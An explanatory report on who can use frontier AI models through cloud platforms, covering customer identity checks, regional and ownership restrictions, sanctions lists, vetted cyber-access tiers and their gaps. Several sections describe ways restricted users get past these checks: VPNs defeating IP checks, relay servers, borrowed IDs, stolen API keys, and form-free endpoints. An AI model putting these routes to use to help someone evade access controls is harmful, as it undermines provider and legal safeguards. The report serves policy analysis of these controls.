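# Who can use frontier AI models through the cloud: customer checks, regional restrictions and where they fail

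## How frontier models are sold through the cloud, and whom the controls are meant to exclude

A hosted model runs on a provider's machines and answers requests over the internet, so users never have a copy of the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, this way. Because the provider handles every request, it can decide who gets an answer. Providers restrict access through customer checks, country lists, ownership rules and monitoring, partly by choice and partly because US law requires it.

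The alternative to a hosted model is an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that developers of open-weight models let others download the weights and run the model on their own machines. After that, the developer has no practical way to take the model back, whereas the provider of a hosted model can refuse a customer at the start or cut off access later.

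### Three ways to reach a model

A customer can go straight to the developer, through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model.

Many businesses instead buy access through a cloud platform, a service that rents out computing and also sells access to hosted models, because they already have an account and are billed monthly there. The large platforms are Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells models through Amazon Bedrock; Microsoft, which sells them through Microsoft Foundry; and Google Cloud. Each offers models from several developers. Bedrock, for example, carries models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

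A customer cannot tell from the bill who runs the model. The arrangements for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, differ even within a single cloud platform. The table draws on Google Cloud's product page and three Anthropic setup guides: *Claude Platform on AWS*, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* and *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

| Route to Claude | Who bills the customer | Who runs the model |
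|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic, on its own machines or Microsoft's |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google | Anthropic |

The controls depend on which company runs the model, because it can examine the prompts, and which company bills the customer, because it knows the account holder and the means of payment. On Bedrock, AWS does both and promises customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic, so Anthropic depends on AWS to notice users whom Anthropic's terms exclude. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the prompts and answers, while AWS processes the billing and identity data.

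The remaining route is through a reseller, which buys access and sells it on, or an aggregator, which offers many developers' models through one account. The provider's direct customer is then the intermediary rather than the person using the model. Providers restrict this practice to varying degrees. OpenAI warns that it may block an account for using its service, or "offering access" to it, outside the countries it supports. Microsoft does not sell Claude to customers on Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which its resellers manage.

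### The path of one request

A small software company that wants to use Claude Platform on AWS first needs an AWS account, so AWS can run the first check, on the company's contact details and means of payment.

Payment is a useful point at which to check a customer's country, because a card or billing account is tied to one. Microsoft requires a paid subscription with a billing account in a country where Anthropic offers the models for purchase. On its own service, Anthropic tells customers whose card is declined to confirm that their billing address is in a supported location.

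The company then ticks a box to accept Anthropic's licence agreement and AWS's customer agreement. Nobody verifies anything at this step, but a customer who accepts in bad faith has broken a contract, and the provider can later close the account on that ground.

Anthropic then emails a setup link and asks for the organisation's name, entity type, country and intended use. It could check these answers against a company register or a sanctions list, but the guide lists no supporting documents for the customer to submit.

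Once it has an account, the company can create a credential, which is a key, token or password that a computer accepts as proof that a request comes from an authorised account. On AWS, this can be either an API key, a long string that works much like a password, or a secret that the customer's software uses to compute a new signature for each request. The company's administrator decides which employees and programs may use either kind, so the provider relies on the customer for this check.

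The company then sends a prompt. AWS's gateway verifies the credential, attaches a token that authenticates the account, and forwards the request to Anthropic. AWS can check the network address the request came from. Anthropic can run the prompt through classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) and can refuse to answer or keep the exchange for review. Its Foundry guide mentions classifier scores and flagged content that Anthropic retains. If the request isn't blocked, the model's answer returns by the same route.

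The gateway confirms that the sender has a valid credential for a paying account, but nothing in the request identifies the person who sent it. Anything else the provider knows about the customer comes from the earlier steps or from monitoring the account's activity.

Bedrock's process is shorter. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, every model is on by default for an account with the right permissions and a valid payment method, and the customer accepts a model's licence by using it. Anthropic also requires first-time customers to fill in a form with their company name, website, industry and intended use. A student or lone developer may give a GitHub profile or personal portfolio instead of a company website. AWS grants access immediately on submission, so a person is unlikely to have read the form by then, and one submission from an organisation's main account covers all its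 other accounts. AWS requires the form at only one of Bedrock's two endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. The form is therefore a weak barrier to access, though it may later help an investigator compare what a customer promised with what the account did.

### Whom the lists name

A restricted user is a person or organisation that a law or a provider's terms exclude from a model. Who counts as restricted depends on several lists, which different bodies wrote for different purposes. The lists overlap less than one might expect.

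The main day-to-day controls are the developers' own lists. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, which omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Using the API or offering access to it anywhere not listed can get an account blocked or suspended. On its face, this regional restriction covers where the service is used and offered, not who owns the customer. Anthropic's terms also exclude companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. Anthropic has since added an ownership rule, which excludes companies because of who owns or controls them, wherever they are registered.

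The US Treasury administers a comprehensive embargo against Cuba and Iran and separate embargoes against named persons, such as designated terrorists and drug traffickers, according to export regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance site. These sanctions are legally binding and cover services, so a US company cannot sell a sanctioned customer access to a hosted model, even if the model stays on the provider's servers. They also apply to companies in which sanctioned persons own 50% or more. The United States has no comprehensive embargo on China, however, and a company is not put on the Treasury's lists merely for being Chinese.

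The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain places or people. Its Entity List names parties that it suspects of acting against US national security, and exporters need a licence to deal with them, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The list governs exports, so it restricts use of a hosted model only if answering a request counts as exporting something. It has also traditionally applied only to the named company, not to legally separate subsidiaries that BIS has not listed. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule to cover foreign subsidiaries at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended it. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s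 50% Rule*.

The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence act, identifies companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. It is the weakest of the lists for restricting access to AI models, because its direct legal effect falls on the Pentagon's own purchasing. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on it, but US companies may still sell AI services to their Singapore subsidiaries, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (July 2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* investigation. Alibaba is contesting its listing in a US court.

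BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the export regulations places countries under a US arms embargo in Country Group D:5. The group includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Membership triggers licence requirements for advanced chips and, since 19 November 2026, has also affected compute access, which means renting processors to run one's own software. It does not in itself forbid anyone to send a prompt to a hosted model. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips) to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*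 adds that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

That rule comes closer to regulating hosted models than earlier chip rules did, since Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads it as also covering data-centre customers that train or provide models for such companies. It still limits processing power, however. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models. US restrictions mostly name countries and companies rather than models. One exception was the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that Anthropic suspend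 two named models for all foreign nationals.

The lists do not cover the same countries. At least eleven D:5 countries, including Iraq, Cambodia, Libya and Afghanistan, are on OpenAI's supported list. A programmer in Phnom Penh may therefore open an OpenAI account, while a Cambodian company that wants to rent a large cluster of American chips falls under the November rule. OpenAI does not support Hong Kong, but Google says its services are available there. The term "restricted user" is therefore informative only when accompanied by the name of the list and the activity it restricts.

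### What the controls are for

Developers and officials give several reasons for keeping people out, and the reasons do not all call for the same check.

Military and intelligence use is the concern raised most often. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the company cannot easily resist, wherever it operates and whatever its staff would prefer. A foreign subsidiary with access to Claude could therefore build applications that end up serving the military. If this is right, providers need to check who owns a subsidiary, and its address hardly matters. But the announcement describes no case in which a company was compelled in this way. OpenAI sells to some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce safeguards and watch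 for misuse, and told the *Financial Times* that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". The underlying disagreement between the two companies is about whether a provider would notice such misuse in time.

In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of a cyber operation against about thirty targets. The attackers had built their own software around the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the episode and argues that such software and the operators' skill matter a great deal, while open-weight models have been catching up on cyber tasks. If so, shutting a capable group out of hosted models would hinder it, though probably less than headlines about the attack suggested. A list of supported countries also does not exclude criminals who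 live in one of them.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only a large supply of answers, which any paying customer can get from a hosted model, so nobody has to steal the weights. Anthropic gives distillation as one reason for its ownership rule, partly on the commercial grounds that Chinese companies could use the technique to compete with American ones. The worry can still be sincere, but developers have a commercial interest in preventing distillation that they do not have in, say, preventing espionage. Google prohibits distillation in its usage policy but still sells in Singapore and Hong Kong, in effect betting on policing how customers use its models rather than excluding them.

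### Four test cases

Four cases put each control to the test.

1. **A person in a blocked country opens an account.** The developer's terms exclude this person because of location, and sanctions may do so as well if the country is Iran or Cuba. The provider has a form, a payment method and a network address to go on. The person has some influence over all of them.

2. **A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company signs up.** Its registration, office and bank account are in Singapore, and it tells no lies on the form. OpenAI and Google have confirmed sales to customers of this kind, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) reports are legal under US rules, while Anthropic's terms exclude them.

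3. **A customer buys access from a relay.** A relay, also called a transfer station, is a server that pools accounts and forwards other people's requests. The customer has no account with the provider and has accepted none of its terms. The provider sees only the server.

4. **A thief holds a lawful customer's credential.** The account is genuine, its owner pays the bills, and every answer on the sign-up form was true. The thief runs the model at the owner's expense, a crime that security researchers call LLMjacking, and arrives only after the checks at sign-up are over.

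## Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they have four parts. The first is identification, in which the bank asks for details such as a person's name, address and date of birth, or a company's registered name and number. The second is verification, in which the bank compares those details with something the customer did not write, such as a passport or a company register. Third, if the customer is a company, the bank looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US banking rules set the ownership threshold at 25% of the shares. The fourth is continuing due diligence, in which the bank records what business the customer expects to do and, for as long as the account is open, looks into transactions that do not fit.

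A provider can do one part of the customer check well and still miss a restricted user. Identification alone relies on the customer to tell the truth. A verified company may have an owner the provider never asked about, and a company whose owners are all known may later give its login to someone else. For ordinary models, the cloud platforms mostly just identify the customer. The developers do further checks on only some customers, and reserve the most thorough ones for people who want to use a model for security work.

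### Amazon Bedrock's first-use form

Until October 2025, Amazon Bedrock customers had to switch on each model by hand. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced the end of that step, and AWS retired the page on which customers had requested models. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* advises companies that relied on the page to write permission policies instead, which let administrators block their staff from using a model or a whole family of models. These policies give AWS no information about the company, so for most models AWS relies on what it learned when the customer opened the account.

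For Anthropic's models, the first-use form adds a little more. AWS lists its fields in the instructions for developers:

| Field | What the customer enters |
|---|---|
| Company name | Up to 128 characters |
| Company website | Up to 128 characters |
| Intended users | Internal, external or both |
| Industry | Up to 128 characters |
| Other industry | Up to 128 characters |
| Use cases | Up to 8,192 characters of free text |

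The form has no field for a country, a registration number, an owner or the name of the person filling it in, though AWS may know some of these things from the account. A program can submit the form as easily as a person can. According to AWS's *PutUseCaseForModelAccess*, the server responds to a successful submission with code 201, which means that it has created a record. In KYC terms, the form identifies the customer, but the documentation describes no step before access begins at which anyone verifies the answers by checking a company register or even opening the customer's website.

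The process differs slightly in AWS GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for US government work. According to the instructions, customers there will hear whether access is "granted or denied based on your answers", so a refusal is at least possible.

One submission can cover all of an organisation's accounts. If head office writes a sentence about a customer-service chatbot on the form, the same submission can also cover an account that a subsidiary opens a year later for another purpose. The organisation has to fill in the form again only for opt-in regions, which are data-centre locations that customers must activate themselves.

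AWS says that bedrock-mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints, needs no form. AWS rebuilt Bedrock's website around that endpoint in June 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026), so a shrinking share of new customers probably has to fill in the form. A month later, a tester in Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) changed a data retention setting and then got answers through bedrock-mantle from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models on general sale. The tester may have already filled in the form for that account, so the test doesn't prove that a new customer would get through.

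AWS seems to run some checks that its instructions don't mention. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked despite verified IAM, Marketplace, Billing, and Bedrock service*, a thread on AWS's help forum, a customer with a valid card and the right permissions could not submit the form. The customer later reported that this was because the account was new and AWS wanted to see more activity first. This is one customer's report, and a check on an account's age looks more like a defence against payment fraud than a check on identity. But the customer was also due to meet a sales representative and a technical developer, and the form alone doesn't require contact with a person.

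### Microsoft and Google Cloud

Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* describes an earlier, stricter system in which customers chose their use cases on a registration form and could use OpenAI's models only for those. Under the current policy, every customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, may use most of the models that Microsoft itself sells for any purpose its terms permit. Customers must register only if they want to use a model Microsoft designates as Limited Access, turn off the content filters, or change the abuse monitoring.

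Microsoft tends to apply the Limited Access label to new and capable models. It required registration for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, for GPT-5 and GPT-5-codex in 2025, and for several image generators, but not for GPT-5's smaller versions. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra through the same programme. Customers approved for GPT-5 got GPT-5-codex automatically, so Microsoft seems to approve mainly the customer rather than a particular use. However, it required a new application for computer-use-preview, a model that operates software through the screen, even from customers it had already approved for other models.

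Microsoft sets the eligibility criteria and keeps wide discretion over them. The criteria are most explicit for customers who want to turn off filters or monitoring, who must generally be "managed", meaning that a Microsoft account team looks after them. An account team probably knows its customers better than it could from a form. But Microsoft has told customers that it cannot accept requests to become managed, so a small company with an excellent reason to change the filters has no obvious way to qualify. The requirement favors commercially important customers, and commercial importance is at best loosely related to trustworthiness.

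Microsoft also limits Claude in Foundry to customers on Enterprise or MCA-E subscriptions, which are contracts for larger organisations. Everyone else has a default quota of zero requests per minute.

Google Cloud controls access to partner models, including Claude, through permissions. It says a customer's administrator must give an employee one role to make purchases and another to send prompts. If the company restricts which Google services its staff may use, the administrator must also allow the purchasing service. These steps determine which employees may spend the company's money but don't verify the company's identity, so Google has to rely on what it collected when the customer set up the account and its billing. Individual models can have additional terms, as some Claude models do for security work.

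These differences matter because the same model is often sold in several places. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available in Anthropic's own applications and on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. A two-person company or a restricted user that Foundry turns away can go to Bedrock instead. Microsoft's higher threshold therefore does more to protect Microsoft than to limit who can use the model.

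### Document checks by the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun asking some customers of their own services for identity documents. OpenAI started in April 2025 with a status called Verified Organization. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that the status required a government ID from a supported country, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

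OpenAI now runs two checks, business verification and identity verification, and may require either or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a company undergoing business verification gives its legal name, its address and, on request, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records, and may ask for proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. For identity verification, a person photographs an original ID and may have to take a selfie, which OpenAI compares with the photo on the ID. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

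Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which Persona Identities, a specialist company, asks for a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. Someone verifying a business also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

Both checks are verification as bankers use the term, because the provider compares the customer's statement with a document or record from someone else. Neither developer applies them to everyone. Anthropic asks for verification "for a few use cases" and during routine checks on its platform. An OpenAI customer who fails the check can keep using whatever access the account already had. The published requirements don't include a list of the company's owners, although OpenAI's compliance screening could identify some of them.

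### Vetted tiers for cyber-capable models

A model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Often both would send the same prompt, so a classifier that reads only the prompt must either refuse both or answer both. A provider that knows who is asking can answer the defender and refuse the attacker. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's plan that April as a shift from limiting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

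OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue makes several general models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models built for security, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, and covers authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply for Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, but they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device used to log in. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from network addresses on an approved list.

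Anthropic began with tighter limits, deciding entirely at its own discretion who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In October 2026 it added a graded programme. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
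| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Proof of professional testing work | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why the lower tier is not enough |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The evidence Anthropic asks for before granting Red Team Access is much harder to invent than an answer on Bedrock's form. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.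 For some other requirements, it accepts the customer's word. For example, organisations attest that they use strong login methods and, in the upper tiers, that they run background checks on staff.

These programmes control access to a kind of help more than access to a model. An unverified customer can still use GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard safeguards. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including the "enhanced" due diligence they apply to riskier customers. That comparison fits well. His comparison between blocking suspicious commands and monitoring bank accounts for unusual transactions is less convincing, because a bank measures customers against their own expected business, whereas Anthropic's standard safeguards block certain security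 work for anyone without approval.

Even careful vetting can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification for individual Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to reapply. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures, which work alongside the safeguards on the models, to prevent all misuse.

### Whether the checks carry over to the clouds

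Approval for the vetted tiers carries over to other clouds because the developers built a way to link accounts. A company that has passed Anthropic's checks can connect its accounts on other clouds by running a command that proves it administers them, then turn on its tier for those accounts. On Google Cloud's own service, the customer must also accept a safety agreement and allow data to flow to Anthropic.

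Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag, but Bedrock does not yet support this. For now, only organisations with an exemption from the data-retention rules can use the programme there. AWS promises not to share customers' prompts with Anthropic, which appeals to customers who care about confidentiality but prevents Anthropic from following up its initial check in the usual way.

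OpenAI's security models became available on Bedrock in August 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) tells customers to enrol with OpenAI first. They can then use the models through bedrock-mantle, the same endpoint that offers Claude without requiring a form. AWS also offers Claude Mythos Preview there. The lack of a form hardly matters for such models, because the developer has already run a far better check.

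The developers' document checks mostly don't apply when customers use ordinary models through a cloud provider. OpenAI warns that approval for one access route does not necessarily activate another, and AWS's general instructions for model access don't mention OpenAI's organisation verification. A customer whom OpenAI would ask for a passport on its own API may therefore not be asked for one on Bedrock. AWS could refuse that customer on other grounds, but it would have to find them itself.

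### The organisation and the person at the keyboard

A business check establishes that a company exists and that the applicant may act for it. Most of the people who then use the model are employees the provider has never met. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access covers every user in the organisation, although probably only one of them showed Anthropic an ID. The two upper tiers are stricter, although the company still decides who uses each seat. It may add only members of the team it named in the application, and if it exceeds its seat limit on Anthropic's own platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

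Verifying a person's identity does not establish which company they work for. An engineer can show a genuine passport and a matching selfie while working for a company that the provider's terms exclude. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected OpenAI to tie each developer to a single client organisation, partly because this would make organisations easier to vet. The rule makes it harder for one engineer to get access for several companies, but an engineer can still get access for one excluded company.

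A selfie also shows only who was present when it was taken. After that, the provider identifies the customer by a login or credential, and in most business use software sends the requests with nobody at a keyboard. The provider could ask for a new selfie from time to time, but that check doesn't work on automated requests.

### The case against stricter checks

Developers first objected on privacy grounds. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer feared that an ID-checking partner would go bankrupt and auction off people's biometric data, or lose it to hackers. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images under a contract limiting their use to verification and fraud prevention, and that Anthropic does not copy them or train models on them. These promises address deliberate misuse but do less to protect against a break-in, because the images of passports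 and faces are still stored somewhere. People whose images are stolen cannot change their faces as easily as they could change a password.

The checks also lock out honest people. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complains of being locked out after passing the ID check, with no reason given and no second attempt allowed. *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026) concerns a verification that locked after the software misread the language of a document. Forum complaints don't show how often this happens. But OpenAI confirms on its help page that staff cannot override a result or explain it in detail, which makes each mistake harder on the customer. Anthropic lets customers try several times and then ask for help, which seems an easy improvement.

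Stricter checks also take time and money, which is less of a burden for a large company because it probably already has a security certificate and a legal department. A new testing firm does not, and if it has none of the recognised proofs, it must wait a year before it can apply for Red Team Access. The developers can reply that they offer other routes. Individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which has a two-day target for decisions. Microsoft's restriction to managed customers is harder to defend because it has no comparable alternative.

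Foreign developers face a further problem because OpenAI accepts IDs only from certain countries and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. But OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so a Russian programmer who has settled in Berlin could use a German one. Someone who has just arrived, or whose only papers are digital, may have to wait.

Helton finds it unclear whether Anthropic's programme reflects real concern about safety or a wish to avoid liability when an AI-assisted break-in makes the news. Anthropic could have both motives, and neither affects whether a check stops an attacker.

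The best argument for checking identities is that it lets a developer help legitimate customers it might otherwise refuse. A developer that cannot tell a hospital's security team from a criminal gang must refuse both or help both. The argument is strong for a few thousand specialists who want help with dangerous tasks, because they get more from the model in return. It is a much weaker reason to demand a passport from everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet, because they would take the same risk with their data and gain nothing.

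### What these checks do in the four test cases

Bedrock's form is unlikely to stop a person in a blocked country, because it does not ask about countries. A document check is a real obstacle, at least at OpenAI, because the person needs an original ID from a supported country and perhaps a matching face. It only affects customers whom the provider asks for ID, and it stops those who have no such ID and cannot find someone willing to lend theirs and, if necessary, appear for the face check. A person with a second passport from a supported country can still pass, because an ID shows which country issued it, not where its holder is.

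The Singapore subsidiary passes every identity check, because its name, address and registration number are genuine and its director can show a valid ID. OpenAI sells to such companies anyway. Anthropic excludes them if companies from unsupported regions own more than 50%, but an identity check doesn't reveal who owns a company. Anthropic would have to look up the shareholders using the registration number.

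A relay's customers avoid the provider's checks because only the operator has to pass them. Limiting each ID to one account still helps, because a relay needs many accounts and its operator would have to find many real people to verify them. This raises the relay's costs but doesn't shut it down, and it works only where the provider requires verification. The vetted tiers are better protected. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or forward access, and Anthropic does not yet allow its vetted customers to build products in which outsiders prompt the model. A dishonest operator can ignore these terms, but a vetted firm that does so risks its reputation and its approval.

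A thief who uses a stolen credential doesn't have to pass the provider's customer checks, because the victim already has. If the thief stole a chat account login, the provider might still catch them by unexpectedly asking for a selfie. The provider can't do this with a stolen API key, and a key is worth more if its owner was verified more thoroughly.

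## Checking where the customer is

A customer who passes an identity check may still be in a blocked country, so a provider enforcing a regional restriction needs another way to find out where its customers are. Cloud companies can cause confusion here by using "region" to mean the location of their data centers, which has little to do with where customers are.

### Four meanings of "region"

On a cloud platform, a region is a group of data centres, such as the one AWS runs in northern Virginia. In an AI developer's terms of service, it usually means a country where people may use the service. A provider can check which country a customer is in from the billing account or the network address of each request, but these may indicate different countries.

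Suppose a German company pays for Claude on Bedrock and has set its software to send requests to Virginia. One of its engineers is visiting a supplier in Shanghai. Her laptop connects through the company's virtual private network (VPN), which passes her traffic through a server in Dublin, so websites receive that server's address instead of the laptop's. Her request involves four countries, though she hasn't lied to anyone.

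| Meaning of "region" | In the example | How the provider learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre that answers | United States | The customer or the platform chooses it |
| Country of the billing account | Germany | Payment card, billing address, account details |
| Country of the network address | Ireland | A database that matches addresses to countries |
| Country where the person sits | China | No direct check |

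Anthropic does not allow people in China to use Claude, so a customer visiting China is a restricted user during her trip. Only her location would reveal this, and the provider cannot check it.

The data centre's location is the least informative of the four. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a Bedrock customer can keep its requests in one region, let AWS route them within a wider area such as the EU or Japan, or let AWS route them to any supported commercial region in the world. Customers choose mostly by the laws on where their data may go and by price, since worldwide routing costs less for some models. Google Cloud offers a similar choice. Yao and Pareek (2025), in *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI*, warn that Google's worldwide option doesn't guarantee where the processing will happen.

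A cloud's list of regions shows where its machines accept requests, but people often misread it as a list of permitted customers. For Claude Opus 5.5, Bedrock's list includes Bahrain, Taipei and Cape Town but neither Hong Kong nor mainland China. That omission doesn't keep anyone out, because a customer in Hong Kong could select Singapore instead. Companies in countries without a data centre can also be customers. A firm in Nairobi, for example, can select Cape Town.

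In Microsoft Foundry, a customer's eligibility for Claude depends on its billing country, and Microsoft adds that Anthropic's own policy on supported regions may also apply. Separately, customers must set up the model in one of two data-centre regions, one in the eastern United States and the other in Sweden. Microsoft's setup guide lists one error for choosing the wrong data-centre region, which the customer can fix by switching to one of those two, and another for having an ineligible billing country, which switching does not fix.

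One AWS customer seems to have run into the same distinction in 2024. In *Bedrock Claude Model Access Request Failure*, a thread on AWS's help forum, AWS refused the customer access to Claude even though the customer had full control of the account and had selected a US data centre region, Virginia. The error message said that the offer was "not available to accept in this country" or not meant for that account. AWS had granted the customer's requests for Meta's Llama 2 and one of Amazon's own models. AWS Support then told the customer that the restriction was on the account. The customer never names the country, though another user guessed China.

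A billing country shows where the payer is, which for a large company may be a head office far from the people using the model. The network address gives a closer indication of where the user is. Every request includes the address the response must be sent to, and commercial databases match blocks of addresses to countries, so a provider can look up the country almost instantly and refuse the request. This works against people who don't try to hide their location, but it mostly fails against a VPN because the lookup finds the VPN server's location instead of the user's. Providers can block addresses they know belong to VPN services, but many companies route all their staff's traffic through VPNs for security, so a strict block would also shut out lawful customers.

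Providers have to infer where a customer is. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that "likely originated in China" and wrote social media posts for a covert influence campaign. The users connected through VPNs, which got them past the IP address check. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese while posing online as Americans. OpenAI banned the accounts only after they had used the service.

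Developers try to make evasion harder by requiring several signs of a customer's location to agree. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks for a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, and since April 2026 has also required an ID and selfie check for some users. A VPN only disguises the customer's IP address. Someone in a blocked country also needs a foreign card, a foreign phone number and sometimes a foreign passport. These are harder to get than a VPN, though many people who have lived abroad have all three.

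### The same model with different borders

Each seller sets its own conditions, so a customer may be able to buy a model from one seller but not from another. Microsoft does not sell Claude in Foundry to enterprise accounts located in South Korea. AWS's Bedrock accepts requests for Claude at its Seoul data centres, so Korean companies can probably buy it there. When Claude became generally available in Foundry in July 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in its headline that European enterprises could not deploy it. Bedrock, by contrast, offers Claude from Frankfurt, Paris and several other European cities.

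AWS has separate lists of regions for Bedrock and for Claude Platform on AWS, the service on which Anthropic runs the model. The Claude Platform list includes Ohio, São Paulo and Dublin. AWS (2026) recommends Claude Platform to customers that don't have to keep their data in a particular place. A German hospital that must keep patient records in the EU would do better with Bedrock, which can confine requests to EU regions. The restriction in this case is on where the data may go, and both services would accept the hospital as a customer.

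The formal rule for Claude in China is the same through Amazon Bedrock as through Anthropic's own API. AWS told Reuters in August 2024, in a report carried by ThePrint, that Anthropic's licence prohibits access from China through either. Amazon's marketing had been less clear. After Reuters contacted the company, it added a note to dozens of posts on its Chinese-language channels saying that some services were not available in its China regions, and removed several promotional posts.

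For OpenAI's models the routes disagree, and the disagreement has lasted more than two years.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and China

OpenAI had never officially offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, but until mid-2024 many developers there reached its API through VPNs and intermediary servers. In June 2024 it announced that it would start blocking API traffic from places it did not support on 9 July. According to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*, OpenAI did not elaborate on its reasons.

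Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models. It told the newspaper that nothing had changed in Hong Kong, where it had offered them to businesses since March 2023. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* reported the same answer for mainland China. In both places Microsoft served "eligible customers" from data centres elsewhere. Its only comment on the difference in policy was that OpenAI was an independent company that made its own decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure* noted that, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's Chinese cloud business used its official social media account to invite developers to switch to its service. Zhipu, Baidu and other Chinese companies were offering the same developers discounts and help with the move.

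Later in 2024, Microsoft told customers by email that only enterprises could now subscribe to OpenAI's models in mainland China, according to Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. The email cited "local regulatory requirements", so this restriction came from Chinese rules rather than American fears about China. It closed the only legitimate route for individuals on the mainland.

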